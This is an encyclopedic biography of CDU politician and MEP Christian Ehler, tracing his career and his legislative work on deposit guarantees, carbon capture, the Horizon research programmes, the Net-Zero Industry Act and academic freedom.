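# Christian Ehler: Career and Role in European Union Research Policy

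## Education, business career and first years in politics, 1963 to 2009

Christian Ehler (born 17 August 1963) is a German politician of the Christian Democratic Union (CDU). He has been a Member of the European Parliament (MEP) since 20 July 2004 and belongs to the centre-right EPP Group. His main field is research and industrial policy. The European Union funds research through multi-year framework programmes, each with its own set of laws, and Ehler has worked on three in a row. *Christian Ehler*, a 2026 speaker biography from the European Innovation Council, describes him as rapporteur, or lead negotiator for the Parliament, on all three, although for the first two he led on an accompanying law and not on the main regulation. He has also chaired the Parliament's science and technology panel since 2022.

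His first term had little to do with research programmes. He spent much of it on bank deposits and coal.

### How a law passes through the Parliament

An EU law normally starts with a proposal from the European Commission, the Union's executive. The Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the national governments sit, must then agree on the same text. This procedure was called codecision in Ehler's first term and is now called the ordinary legislative procedure.

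A committee does most of the Parliament's work on a proposal. It picks one MEP as rapporteur, who writes a draft report. For a law, the report is a list of amendments to the Commission's text, usually with a sentence or two justifying each. Other MEPs table their own amendments, the committee votes, and then the full Parliament votes. Meanwhile, the rapporteur negotiates with the Council. Under the Parliament's Rule 215, the political groups also name shadow rapporteurs, who follow the file and negotiate compromise texts with the rapporteur, according to the European Parliament's *Relazioni in quanto relatore ombra Christian Ehler*. A coordinator leads one group's members in one committee and bargains with the other groups over who gets which report.

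A rapporteur has one vote, like any other member, but gains influence by writing the first draft of the Parliament's position and speaking for the Parliament in negotiations with the Council.

### Munich, Washington and Hennigsdorf

Ehler was born in Munich. Powerbase's *Christian Ehler*, which reproduces an older CV, and Knowledge4Innovation's *Christian Ehler* both give this birthplace. Falling Walls' *Christian Ehler*, a conference biography, gives Potsdam instead. The error almost certainly comes from the EPP Group's *Christian Ehler*, which opens "Born in 1963. Potsdam (Brandenburg)." Potsdam is a separate entry there and refers to his political base. The conference biography follows the group's text nearly line for line but combines the two entries.

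After leaving school in 1984, he trained at the Deutsche Journalistenschule, a journalism school in Munich, and from 1986 studied journalism, politics and economics at the city's Ludwig Maximilian University. He spent 1989 and 1990 at American University in Washington. As a student he interned with Otto Graf Lambsdorff, a liberal member of the German parliament, and with the US senator John Heinz. Green Transition's *Jan Christian Ehler* also lists a period as a research associate with a committee of the US House of Representatives. He received his doctorate in political science in 1993 with a dissertation on American trade policy.

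By then he was already working, according to Powerbase, which lists him as assistant to the managing director of the news agency ddp/ADN in 1990 and 1991. From 1992 to 1997 he worked for the Aigner group of companies, where he rose from staff member to managing director. He then spent a year as managing partner of a small economic research institute, followed by two years running the company behind a railway testing and technology centre for Berlin and Brandenburg.

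In 2000 he became managing director of Biotech GmbH, which ran the biotechnology centre in Hennigsdorf, a town just outside Berlin. The centre offered premises to medical biotechnology companies. He kept the job until 2010, including during about four years in Brandenburg's parliament and about six in the European Parliament. According to Powerbase, he listed the post in his declarations of financial interests from November 2008 and June 2009.

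The overlap is relevant because of his committee work, though it is not in itself a conflict of interest. Throughout those six years he also served on the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE), which handles EU research funding. He was a substitute member until July 2009 and a full member afterwards.

### State politics and the business wing of the CDU

Ehler entered the Brandenburg state parliament at the election of September 1999. The Social Democrats came first despite heavy losses, the CDU gained, and the two parties formed a grand coalition, according to the Landtag Brandenburg's handbook. Ehler was therefore a backbencher on the government side. He was also the CDU group's spokesman on economic and technology policy, sat on the committees for economic affairs and for European affairs and development, and was a substitute on the budget and finance committee. His policy brief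 was close to his day job, first at the railway centre and then at the biotechnology centre.

He built his party career in the Mittelstands- und Wirtschaftsunion (MIT), the CDU's association for small and medium-sized businesses. His biographies also disagree about his posts there. The EPP Group's page lists him as vice-chairman of the Brandenburg branch from 2000 to 2010. The older CV on Powerbase lists him as the branch's chairman from November 2000 and, separately, as federal vice-chairman from October 2003. The CV is better evidence because it dates from when he held the posts, gives a month for each and separates the state and federal offices. The "vice" on the EPP Group's page probably comes from the federal title. He joined the CDU's state executive in May 2003, a year before the European election, and gave up the federal MIT office in 2007.

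### The 2004 election and the "MEP for Brandenburg"

In 2004 Germany elected its 99 MEPs by nationwide proportional representation, without constituencies, and a party needed 5 per cent of the national vote to win any seats. Parties could run either one common list for all states or separate lists for individual states. The CDU ran a separate list in Brandenburg, according to the official account of the vote there, Landesbetrieb für Datenverarbeitung und Statistik Brandenburg's *Europawahl 13.06.2004* (2004). Votes for a party's state lists count together towards its national total, and its seats are then divided among those lists in proportion to their votes.

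Ehler was first on the Brandenburg list and the only candidate on it to win a seat. *Bundesergebnisse Überblick*, a set of results from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, which is close to the CDU, lists 40 successful CDU candidates, with Ehler the only one from Brandenburg. He was new to the Parliament, while most of the others had also won seats in 1999.

The CDU took 23.95 per cent of the vote in Brandenburg, or 133,588 votes, about five points less than in 1999 and its weakest share in any state. The PDS, successor to East Germany's ruling party, came first with 30.88 per cent. Turnout in Brandenburg was only 26.91 per cent, against 43 per cent nationally. Ehler still won a seat because of his place on the list and the Christian Democrats' strong national result.

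The label "MEP for Brandenburg" reflects how the CDU organises itself and has no legal meaning. Three other candidates from the state won seats on the same day from their parties' national lists, where the Social Democrat was 20th, the PDS candidate second and the Green 11th.

Ehler began on the Parliament's international trade committee and moved in April 2005 to the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs, where he stayed until the term ended. Parltrack's *Christian Ehler*, a compilation of the Parliament's records, also lists him in the bureau of his political group from April 2007. The EPP Group dates his vice-chairmanship of its German Christian Democrats to November 2006. His early reports ranged from competition among the professions to the renewal of a science agreement with India.

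### The deposit guarantee directive

A deposit guarantee scheme repays savers, up to a limit, when their bank fails. A 1994 EU directive required this limit to be at least 20,000 euros. It gave the authorities 21 days to establish that a bank could not pay, and the scheme then had three months to repay savers, which it could extend twice by three months each time.

Ehler had already written a report on these rules in 2007, on the Parliament's own initiative. According to Parltrack's summary of the resolution, MEPs wanted a higher minimum tied to economic development, but agreed with the Commission that changes to the law should wait for more research. On 7 October 2008, during the banking crisis, the EU's governments committed to guaranteeing at least 50,000 euros per saver. Eight days later the Commission proposed to write that into law and to raise the minimum to 100,000 euros after another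 year. It estimated that the old minimum covered about 65 per cent of eligible deposits, and that the new ones would cover 80 and 90 per cent.

Ehler responded in fifteen days with the European Parliament's *Draft report on the proposal for a directive* (2008). He kept the 50,000 euros but criticised the rest of the text on several points. The Commission wanted savers paid within three days. "A payout within three days is not possible," he wrote, arguing that a deadline schemes were bound to miss would further damage confidence in a crisis. He proposed ten working days, plus an emergency payment of up to 5,000 euros within three days so that people could pay for food and rent.

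He also objected that the Commission had produced no impact assessment. He accepted urgency as an excuse for the first step, but the second was more than a year off, and he thought it should depend on a proper study. He removed the Commission's power to change the ceiling later without a full legislative procedure. The Commission had limited protection to private individuals. He restored it for small and medium-sized companies, whose concerns he knew from the MIT, and warned that jobs would be at risk if they lost their deposits.

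The text then moved quickly. Parltrack's *Deposit guarantee schemes* gives the stages:

| Stage | 100,000 euros from | Time limit for payment |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, 15 October 2008 | end of 2009 | 3 days |
| Ehler's draft, 30 October | end of 2009, if an impact assessment supports it | 10 working days |
| Council position, 2 December | end of 2011 | 20 working days, plus 10 in some cases |
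| Committee vote, 8 December | end of 2009, unless an impact assessment opposes it | 14 days |
| Final directive, March 2009 | end of 2010 | 20 working days, plus 10 in exceptional cases |

The time limits are not quite comparable. The Commission's three days and Ehler's ten began only once the scheme had the depositors' data. The final limit of 20 days runs from the authorities' finding that the bank has failed, and includes the time for collecting the data. The authorities have five working days to make that finding.

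Ehler's draft allowed the rise to 100,000 euros only if a study's findings were favourable. His committee had already weakened this condition considerably, so that the rise would happen unless the findings were unfavourable. The final text also made the rise the default, but required the Commission to propose a change to the law if it found the increase unsuitable or unaffordable.

The Parliament and the Council compromised on the date. The Council's position on the time limit prevailed, and Ehler's ten days remained only as an option for the Commission to examine two years later. The emergency payment, which the committee had turned into a guaranteed minimum of 1,000 euros, was placed in the recitals, the non-binding preamble that explains a law. The Commission kept the power to adjust the ceilings for inflation and also had to report on the needs of small businesses.

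The full Parliament approved the compromise on 18 December 2008 by 556 votes to 21, with three abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Deposit guarantee schemes* (2008). That was nine weeks after the proposal. The 50,000 euro minimum applied from 30 June 2009. The EU kept the 100,000 euro ceiling when it rewrote the rules in 2014.

### Coal and carbon capture

Ehler was a substitute member of ITRE, but substitutes can write reports, and in May 2008 he became the committee's rapporteur on cleaner power from fossil fuels. The report dealt with carbon capture and storage (CCS), which separates carbon dioxide from a power station's exhaust and stores it permanently underground. The Commission had published a strategy for building large demonstration plants. This was another own-initiative report, so the Parliament could press the Commission but not bind it.

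He presented the report in the chamber on 17 November 2008. According to the verbatim record, the European Parliament's *Supporting early demonstration of sustainable power generation from fossil fuels* (2008), he described coal as Europe's only domestic fossil energy source and said it had no future without carbon capture and storage. His committee believed that at least 12 demonstration plants were necessary and that the Commission's measures would not get them built by 2015.

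Most of the report is about who should pay. Income from emissions trading, in which companies buy and sell permits to emit carbon dioxide, would arrive only from 2013, too late for plants that had to be under construction before then. For these early plants, the committee wanted to use money held back in a loan facility of the Seventh Framework Programme, then the EU's research programme. For later years, it suggested either extra emission permits for CCS plants or a block of 500 million permits. Parltrack's *Supporting early demonstration of sustainable power generation from fossil fuels* also lists conditions: strict rules on the long-term safety of storage sites, a wide geographical spread, and a minimum output of 180 megawatts.

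The environment committee had also sent suggestions. The European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on the Environment, Public Health and Food Safety* (2008) refers to a 2005 report on CCS by the UN's climate panel, and the text that ITRE adopted a week later includes the same reference.

Danuta Hübner, speaking for the Commission, welcomed the report but turned down two of its requests. She said the Commission could not assess the costs of each of the 12 plants in detail until competitive tenders had selected the projects. She also said the loan facility had no money to spare, and that using it for carbon capture and storage would mean amending the Seventh Framework Programme. András Gyürk, a Hungarian MEP from Ehler's own group, supported the report but warned that money for carbon capture should not come at the expense of sustainable energy.

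The Parliament adopted the resolution the next day by 474 votes to 66, with 20 abstentions. Green members from Austria, Denmark, Finland and Sweden were among those who voted against it. In July 2009, at the start of his second term, Ehler left the economic committee and became a full member of ITRE.

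## The Horizon research programmes and foreign delegations, 2009 to 2021

Ehler won his second term in the European election of June 2009. He was now a full member of ITRE and could vote on every text before the committee, whereas a substitute votes only when a full member is absent. Parltrack lists him in the bureau of the EPP Group from September 2009 until the end of the term.

The Seventh Framework Programme, whose loan facility Ehler had wanted to use for carbon capture, ran until 2013. ITRE would handle the laws for its successor. In 2011 he was shadow rapporteur on the Parliament's response to an early Commission paper about the new programme. The Commission proposed the programme, named Horizon 2020, at the end of that year.

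### How the law is divided, and which parts were his

A framework programme awards most of its money through competitive calls. In a standard call, at least three organisations from three different countries apply together, independent experts rank the proposals, and the best ones receive grants. Horizon 2020 also funded individual scientists, through the European Research Council, and researchers' training and mobility.

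The Commission split the legislation into several texts, which the European Parliament's *Horizon 2020 Framework Programme for research and innovation 2014-2020* lists. The main regulation sets the programme's objectives, structure and budget. The rules for participation cover who can apply, what share of the costs the EU pays and who owns the results. The specific programme details the research activities and how the Commission is to run them. A separate proposal covers nuclear research. For Horizon Europe (2021-2027), the Commission merged the main regulation and the participation rules into one law, as the Council of the EU noted in 2019.

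| Programme | Law | Rapporteur | Ehler's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon 2020 | Main regulation | Teresa Riera Madurell (Social Democrat, Spain) | Shadow rapporteur |
| Horizon 2020 | Rules for participation | Christian Ehler | Rapporteur |
| Horizon 2020 | Specific programme | Maria da Graça Carvalho (EPP, Portugal) | None |
| Horizon Europe | Main regulation, including participation rules | Dan Nica (Social Democrat, Romania) | Shadow rapporteur |
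| Horizon Europe | Specific programme | Christian Ehler | Rapporteur |

The European Innovation Council calls Ehler rapporteur for both programmes without qualification. In 2018, Agence Europe's *Parliament rapporteur on Horizon Europe wants to bring budget up* also described him as rapporteur on the framework programme. He was still well placed to influence the main regulations because he followed them for the EPP, the largest group in the Parliament.

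### The dispute over overheads

Direct costs, such as a researcher's salary, belong to a single project. Indirect costs, or overheads, cover things that many projects share, such as heating, administration and laboratory upkeep. Under the Seventh Framework Programme, participants with suitable accounts could claim their actual overheads. The EU then paid up to 75 per cent of total eligible costs for non-profit organisations and 50 per cent for industry.

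The Commission wanted to end this option because it thought complicated accounts caused errors and paperwork. It proposed to pay all direct costs, plus a flat 20 per cent of those costs for overheads, whatever the actual overheads were. In October 2012 the national governments raised the flat rate to 25 per cent and allowed bonuses of up to 8,000 euros for researchers, according to Science Business' *Research ministers agree on simpler funding rules for Horizon 2020*.

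Ehler's report kept a flat rate for overheads but let participants claim their actual overheads instead. Non-profit organisations and small companies that chose this would receive 70 per cent of their total costs, and larger companies 50 per cent. The amendment, which EARTO, the European association of research and technology organisations, reproduced in its comments, refers to total costs, so the European Parliament's summary of the report is mistaken in applying the 70 per cent to direct costs only. The report also called for grants to be signed within six months of the application deadline, and for payment within 30 days of the paperwork arriving.

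EARTO was his closest ally. Its secretary general, Christopher Hull, conceded in *Reimbursing the reimbursement* (2013) that a flat rate probably suited 90 or 95 per cent of participants. The rest included some of the largest, whose equipment was too expensive for a flat rate to cover. ScienceGuide's *Full cost model* (2013) reported that the European University Association (EUA) made a different argument for keeping the option. It said the old programme had driven universities to modernise their financial management, and that dropping the option would be a step backward.

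Both organisations nevertheless thought 70 per cent too low and asked for 75. BusinessEurope, which represents employers' federations, went further and called the Parliament's model inadequate. The University of Lincoln's *Horizon 2020 full-costing debate heats up* (2013) summarises BusinessEurope's demand as all direct costs, plus either a flat 30 per cent or the actual overheads.

Ehler also objected that the governments' model would cost 11.5 per cent more than the previous system, which he equated with an 8 billion euro cut and roughly 4,000 fewer projects, according to Joanne O'Dea, in *Doubts for January 2014 start date of Horizon 2020 programme*. For a programme of about 70 billion euros, 11.5 per cent is about 8 billion. The model could be attacked as both too expensive and too stingy because a flat rate overpays participants with low overheads and underpays those with high ones.

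By April 2013 the negotiations had stalled. In late May Ehler offered to restrict the full-cost option to non-profit organisations, according to a press report on the website of CRG, a research institute in Barcelona. He also said the Parliament was ready for a second reading, which could have delayed the programme's start in January 2014. Seán Sherlock, the Irish minister who spoke for the Council, called the funding model a "red line", and on 30 May the ministers refused again. They pointed to a Commission paper on large research facilities. Agence Europe's *Council maintains Horizon 2020 red line* (2013) reported that the paper let participants count some running costs, such as staff and energy, as direct costs if they could attribute them to the project.

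### What the final rules paid

The three institutions reached a deal on 25 June 2013 that left out the full-cost option. Agence Europe's *Agreement on Horizon 2020* (2013) described the option as a lost battle "particularly close to the heart" of Ehler.

Under the final text, published by the Council of the EU, a grant can cover up to 100 per cent of a research project's eligible costs. In innovation actions, which are closer to the market, the ceiling is 70 per cent for companies and 100 per cent for non-profit organisations. Overheads are set at 25 per cent of direct costs, excluding subcontracting.

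For a participant with direct costs of 400,000 euros and no subcontractors, the flat rate adds 100,000 euros, so the grant for a research project can reach 500,000 euros. A company in an innovation action can get at most 70 per cent of that sum, or 350,000 euros. The next table compares the research grant with what a non-profit organisation would have received under Ehler's full-cost option.

| Actual overheads | Actual total cost | Final rules | Ehler's option |
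|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 euros | 480,000 euros | 500,000 euros | 336,000 euros |
| 200,000 euros | 600,000 euros | 500,000 euros | 420,000 euros |
| 400,000 euros | 800,000 euros | 500,000 euros | 560,000 euros |

His option would have paid more than the final rules only where overheads exceeded about 79 per cent of direct costs. Participants with lower overheads would have stayed with the flat rate. Hull put the average research and technology organisation's overheads at about 100 per cent of direct costs, the level in the bottom row, where the participant loses 60,000 euros.

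The League of European Research Universities (LERU) welcomed Ehler's draft in June 2012, according to Agence Europe's *Universities support Ehler's draft report* (2012). A year later its secretary general, Kurt Deketelaere, was glad that the full-cost option had failed. In the interview *LERU* (2013), he said that different rules for different partners would have ruined the simplification, and complained that the talks had become "a personal battle instead of a matter of content". He also argued that a full-cost system capped at 70 per cent would never pay as much as the final package.

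The bottom row shows that "never" is too strong if one looks only at the flat rate. But Deketelaere was also counting on the Commission's promise to let participants reclassify overheads as direct costs. In that row, reclassifying just 48,000 euros would close the gap. Much therefore depended on whether the Commission's auditors would accept such claims. EARTO doubted that they would. It feared endless audit disputes and had asked for written guidance with legal certainty before any decision.

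The Greens disliked the deal for a reason similar to one of Ehler's. Philippe Lamberts, their shadow rapporteur on the participation rules, said it would raise the public share of each project's costs and so mean fewer projects, while industry could receive up to 125 per cent of its direct costs.

The Parliament won concessions elsewhere. Science Business' *Negotiators Reach Informal €70 billion Agreement on Horizon 2020* lists about 4 per cent of the budget for a dedicated small-business instrument, 1 per cent for measures to bring in weaker research regions, and a pilot scheme to get innovations to market faster. The target time for awarding grants became eight months, two more than Ehler's report had proposed. The law also required an evaluation of whether the new rates had made the programme less attractive.

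The Parliament adopted the participation rules on 21 November 2013 by 506 votes to 81, with nine abstentions, according to Parltrack. In the debate the day before, recorded in the European Parliament's *Horizont 2020* (2013), Ehler praised the small-business programme, the help for weaker regions and the faster grants. He criticised the governments over the budget, which the Parliament had wanted to set at 100 billion euros. He did not mention the funding model.

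### Clean Sky 2, the working group and foreign policy

Ehler was also rapporteur on Clean Sky 2, a partnership in which the EU and the aviation industry jointly fund research on cleaner aircraft. The Council decides on such partnerships, and the Parliament gives only an opinion. During his work on the participation rules, the committee had wanted newcomers to be able to join public-private partnerships at any stage, and the final regulation allowed the Commission to set special conditions for calls in aeronautics.

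Once a framework programme is law, the Commission draws up the work programmes, which set out the individual calls for proposals. National governments have a say through a committee of their representatives, but MEPs have no vote. According to Knowledge4Innovation, Ehler started a working group within ITRE to follow how the Commission carried out Horizon 2020. The European Innovation Council's biography of him gives the group's remit as the framework programmes in general. Such a group lets MEPs question officials regularly, but it cannot block a call or reallocate funding.

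Ehler won a third term in the May 2014 election. By then he was also working on foreign and security policy. The Parliament's delegations maintain contact with other countries' parliaments but do not negotiate treaties. Ehler chaired the delegation for the Korean Peninsula from September 2009 to February 2012. He then chaired the delegation for the United States, a country he already knew from his studies, until June 2014. He remained an ordinary member after the election and chaired the US delegation again from February 2017 to July 2019.

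He joined the subcommittee on security and defence as a full member in 2009 and was one of its vice-chairs from September 2014 to July 2019, apart from a few days in January 2017. Parltrack also lists him as rapporteur on a report, begun in 2010, about cooperation between civilian and military forces. He was shadow rapporteur on the investment fund proposed by Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission president from 2014.

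### Horizon Europe and the change of procedure

The Commission proposed Horizon Europe in June 2018. As rapporteur on the specific programme, Ehler produced a committee report with 275 amendments, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Decision of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). His most visible demand was for 120 billion euros in funding over seven years.

The European Parliament's *Specific programme implementing Horizon Europe framework programme for research and innovation 2021–2027* compares this sum with the 94.1 billion euros that the Commission had proposed. The comparison makes his demand look more modest than it was, because the 120 billion is in 2018 prices and the 94.1 billion is in current prices, which include expected inflation. In 2018 prices the Commission had proposed 83.5 billion, so he was asking for about 44 per cent more.

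He also wanted a grant scheme open only to small and medium-sized companies, which would apply alone, at any time and on any subject, for help with incremental innovation. The scheme was separate from the European Innovation Council, a new body for riskier ideas, which the Parliament wanted to build around the Pathfinder and Accelerator instruments. In his amendments, collected in Parltrack's *73 Amendments of Christian Ehler related to 2018/0225(COD)*, he proposed at least 16 billion euros for digital research.

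The full Parliament backed the report on 12 December 2018 by 569 votes to 74, with 20 abstentions. In a short speech after the vote, Ehler said "We were super-fast and we are super-united" and asked the Council for a deal before the 2019 European election. Negotiators settled most of the content by the spring but left the budget open. Parliament approved the partial agreement in April 2019 by 578 votes to 40, with 41 abstentions.

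Until then the Parliament had treated the specific programme as joint legislation, as the Commission had proposed. The European Parliament's summary of the proposal (2018) describes the Parliament and the Council as deciding "on an equal footing". However, the proposal rested on two articles of the EU treaty with different procedures. Article 173(3), on industrial policy, gives the Parliament and the Council joint power, while Article 182(4), on specific programmes for research, lets the Council decide alone after consulting the Parliament.

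The Council insisted on the research article. Parltrack's file on the specific programme shows that by April 2019 the governments were discussing a "Council Decision", with no mention of the Parliament as co-author. The Parliament's legal affairs committee gave an opinion on the legal basis in February 2021, and the procedure then continued as a consultation. On 27 April 2021 MEPs approved the Council's draft by 661 votes to 5, with 33 abstentions, and the Council adopted it on 10 May.

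Under the consultation procedure, the Council must wait for the Parliament's opinion but can ignore it. The Parliament therefore lost its veto over the specific programme, which it had held only because of the Commission's proposal. The specific programme for Horizon 2020 had been subject to the consultation procedure from the start.

The practical loss was probably smaller, because the two sides had negotiated the content before the procedure changed. The Parliament also kept its full powers over the main regulation, though it now had less power over Ehler's own file. The main regulation also contains the participation rules, as the consolidated text in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2021/695* (2025) shows.

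The European Innovation Council became a permanent part of the programme and a single point of contact for innovators, from individuals to small companies. It also took over most of the support for small businesses, although Ehler had wanted a separate scheme for this.

Horizon Europe received far less money than Ehler had sought. A rapporteur on research can demand a budget, but the amount is decided in the negotiations on the EU's overall seven-year budget. During the pandemic the Commission proposed adding 14.6 billion euros from the EU's recovery fund, but the final agreement included much less. The programme received 95.5 billion euros in all, according to EUbusiness' *Horizon Europe* (2026). That is slightly more than the Commission's first proposal in current prices. Ehler's 120 billion would have been about 135 billion in current prices.

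## EPP coordinator and chair of the science and technology panel, since 2019

Ehler began his fourth term on 2 July 2019, with the talks on Horizon Europe still unfinished. He no longer held a leading foreign-policy post. He kept his seat on ITRE and, as Parltrack shows, became a substitute on the Committee on Culture and Education.

The EPP Group elected its committee coordinators the next day. Agence Europe's *Overview of political group coordinators by committee* lists Ehler as coordinator for ITRE, which then had 72 members, and Maria da Graça Carvalho as his deputy. Agence Europe's *EPP Group in European Parliament elects its coordinators for parliamentary committees* reports that the group chose him again on 17 July 2024. He still held the post in 2026.

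### What a coordinator controls

The coordinators share out reports through a points system. Each group receives points in proportion to its size, and its coordinator uses them to bid for reports. A major law takes more points than an own-initiative report. The winning coordinator then decides which colleague becomes rapporteur. After the 2019 election, the EPP had 182 MEPs (EPP Group, 2019), more than any other group, so it had the most points.

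The coordinator also steers the group's voting line in committee. Members may face several hundred amendments in one sitting, and most rely on a list that recommends a yes, a no or an abstention on each. The coordinator settles this list with the colleague who follows the file. MEPs can ignore it, and the whole group can set a different line before a plenary vote. A coordinator therefore has the most influence over technical files that few other members have read.

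Coordinators also speak for their group in public. In November 2019, MEPs held a hearing for Thierry Breton, France's nominee for the Commission. "He has the green light from us," Ehler said afterwards, according to the EPP Group's *Thierry Breton has the experience and skills to be Commissioner* (2019). His approval carried some weight because the coordinators of the committees that question a nominee decide whether the nominee passes.

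Parltrack lists 4,341 amendments under Ehler's name up to January 2025. About a third were also signed by Pernille Weiss, a Danish colleague who sat in the Parliament only from 2019 to 2024. They include 174 amendments on the energy performance of buildings and 162 on companies' duty to check their supply chains, though he was not rapporteur on either law. Coordinators often co-sign their colleagues' amendments, so the figures reflect the reach of the post more than what he drafted himself.

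He kept some work for himself. For four years running he wrote ITRE's opinion on the guidelines for the following year's EU budget, which lists the committee's spending priorities. In 2022 he was rapporteur on a review of how the Commission was running the European Innovation Council. With the culture committee, he worked on a report on the New European Bauhaus, a Commission initiative that links design and architecture with climate policy. He was also a rapporteur for the Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform (STEP), a 2024 law that directs money from existing EU funds to digital, clean and biological technologies. The Commission had wanted 10 billion euros of new money for STEP, but the governments agreed to only 1.5 billion, all of it for defence.

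### The Net-Zero Industry Act

His largest legislative report of the term was on the Net-Zero Industry Act, which is meant to get more clean energy equipment made in Europe. The Commission proposed it on 16 March 2023. The EU imports most of this equipment, and other countries, above all China and the United States, were heavily subsidising their own factories.

The act sets deadlines for permits, gives priority to selected "strategic projects", and makes governments consider more than price when they buy clean technology or auction support for renewable energy. It provides almost no money. Manufacturers benefit only if their technology is on the act's list, so much of the argument was about the list.

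The Commission had drawn up two lists. The long one covered net-zero technologies in general, including some advanced nuclear designs. The short one named eight "strategic" groups, among them solar panels, wind turbines, batteries and heat pumps. The main target, which applied to the short list, was for the EU's factories to be able to meet at least 40 per cent of its annual needs for these technologies by 2030, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs back plans to boost Europe's Net-Zero technology production*.

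Under Ehler, the Parliament merged the lists into one wider list that included nuclear fission and fusion. It kept the 40 per cent target and added a second of 25 per cent of the global market by value, as MaltaToday's *Greens do not back industry law for net-zero manufacturing valleys* reported. It also introduced "net-zero industry valleys", where governments would do part of the environmental assessment in advance so that factories could get permits faster.

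| | Commission, March 2023 | Parliament, November 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity by 2030, as a share of EU needs | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Global share | None | 25% of market value | 15% of world production by 2040 |
| Technologies | Eight strategic groups within a longer list | One wide list, with nuclear | One wide list, with nuclear |

The negotiations with the Council kept the single list but weakened the global target and set a later date for it. According to Eunews, the final act covers all renewables, nuclear power, industrial decarbonisation, grids, energy storage and biotechnology. The targets are benchmarks, and no government or company faces a penalty if the EU misses them.

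The Greens did not back Ehler's report in November 2023. Their German members abstained in one of the plenary votes, unlike the rest of their group, and Henrike Hahn explained their reasons in a statement, *Europe must do more for a competitive green industrial policy*. They wanted the act to concentrate on the industries that matter most for cutting emissions, and objected to nuclear power and to technologies that were not yet mature. They were open to the valleys, but not in nature reserves.

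The objection has some force. Priority is worth less when more projects have it, because permit offices do not gain staff as the list grows. A single benchmark for many technologies can also hide a gap, since plenty of European wind turbines could offset a near absence of European solar panels. But a short list makes officials guess in 2023 which technologies will matter in 2040, and it leaves out heavy industry, which also has to cut its emissions. Ehler cared about this last point, and after the final vote he said the act was "finally creating a business case for industrial decarbonisation in Europe", according to Agence Europe's *Net-Zero Industry Act (NZIA) gets final green light from Parliament* (2024).

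One part of the act dealt with carbon capture, the subject of his 2008 report. The Commission proposed that the EU be able to inject 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year into underground storage by 2030, and that oil and gas producers help provide the sites. In 2008 he had sought funding from research loans and emission permits.

The Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the Net-Zero Industry Act in November 2023 by 376 votes to 139, with 116 abstentions. It reached a deal with the Council on 6 February 2024, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Net-Zero Industry Act makes the EU the home of clean tech manufacturing*. MEPs approved the deal on 25 April by 361 votes to 121, with 45 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs adopt plans to boost Europe's Net-Zero technology production*. Fewer MEPs voted the second time, but the share in favour rose from 60 to 68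 per cent, mostly because fewer abstained. The Council approved the deal in May.

### STOA and the plan for a "watchdog"

In 2022 Ehler also became chair of the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA), which the Parliament set up in 1987 to give MEPs independent advice on new technologies. Eleven committees nominate its 27 members, according to IEU Monitoring (2024). Its bureau consists of the chair, two vice-chairs and the Parliament's vice-president responsible for the panel. STOA commissions studies, holds workshops and runs the European Science-Media Hub, which connects MEPs with scientists and journalists.

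The panel has no legislative role, so it cannot table amendments or draft the Parliament's position, and committees are free to ignore its studies. The chair can decide with colleagues what to study and whom to invite, and can draw attention to the results.

Soon after his election, Ehler told Science Business that the Parliament should "muscle up" and turn the panel into a think tank, an "arbiter and watchdog for the principal framework of science and academia in Europe". He thought that national governments no longer agreed on basic principles of academic life and that the Commission was reluctant to challenge them, so the Parliament had to.

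He was just as critical of the way the Commission gets its scientific advice. Its Joint Research Centre does research and advises on policy, but officials need not take the advice. Ehler said the centre was "somehow wandering around institutionally" and needed a clearer mandate. He also considered the Scientific Advice Mechanism, which gives the Commission independent expert opinions, inadequate. He adapted Henry Kissinger's question about whom to call in Europe, asking whom one should talk to in Brussels for objective scientific advice. He proposed a "new setting" for all the EU institutions but did not describe it.

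The monitoring part of the plan made more progress than the other. In 2022 STOA launched a Forum for Academic Freedom, which holds conferences and publishes studies. Ehler had hoped that the Parliament's president would present a first monitoring report by the end of that year. The full study, by a team led by Peter Maassen of the University of Oslo, came out in 2023, and further editions followed. STOA can name countries where academic freedom is declining, but it cannot force them to change their policies.

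The new setting for scientific advice has not come about. A parliamentary panel could not have created it, because it would need the consent of the Commission, whose own services would lose influence.

On 24 October 2024 the panel re-elected Ehler by acclamation for two and a half years, until the spring of 2027. The European Science-Media Hub's *European Parliament’s Science and Technology Panel (STOA) elects its leaders* (2024) reports that he now called STOA "the best place for a depoliticised debate" on academic freedom, which is a more modest role than arbiter and closer to what the panel can do.

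### Academic freedom: from Horizon Europe to a proposed law

Ehler's interest in academic freedom goes back to the negotiations on Horizon Europe. When the Commission proposed the programme in 2018, Hungary was removing gender studies from its universities and had passed a law that pushed the Central European University from Budapest to Vienna. Ehler complained in a 2022 interview that EU governments had not wanted the Horizon Europe legislation to mention academic freedom. Only the non-binding preamble of the main regulation says that the programme should promote respect for academic freedom.

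Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also guarantees academic freedom, but the Charter binds national governments only when they are applying EU law. Ministers committed themselves to freedom of research in the Bonn Declaration of 2020, though several governments took months to decide whether to sign. Ehler said the declaration "sounds good" but was "not worth the paper" without legal and financial means of enforcement.

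At that point he wanted to write academic freedom into the EU treaties. Every member state has to ratify a treaty change, so a government that restricts its universities could have blocked it. By 2023 he was asking for an ordinary law, which needs only a qualified majority in the Council.

Ehler presented ITRE with a draft legislative-initiative report on protecting freedom of research on 18 September 2023. The Parliament can use such a report to request a law, and the Commission must give reasons if it refuses to propose one. Agence Europe's *Christian Ehler calls for European legal basis to protect freedom of research* describes the debate. Anna Panagopoulou, for the Commission, was happy with most of the text but rejected its claim that the Commission had not used its legal powers. Ehler acknowledged the Commission's efforts, then pointed to Hungary as evidence that its powers were inadequate.

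The Commission had taken Hungary to the EU's Court of Justice over the university law and won in October 2020. But its case relied largely on the rules for international trade in services, because there was no EU law on academic freedom to enforce. By the time of the judgment, the university had moved its teaching to Vienna.

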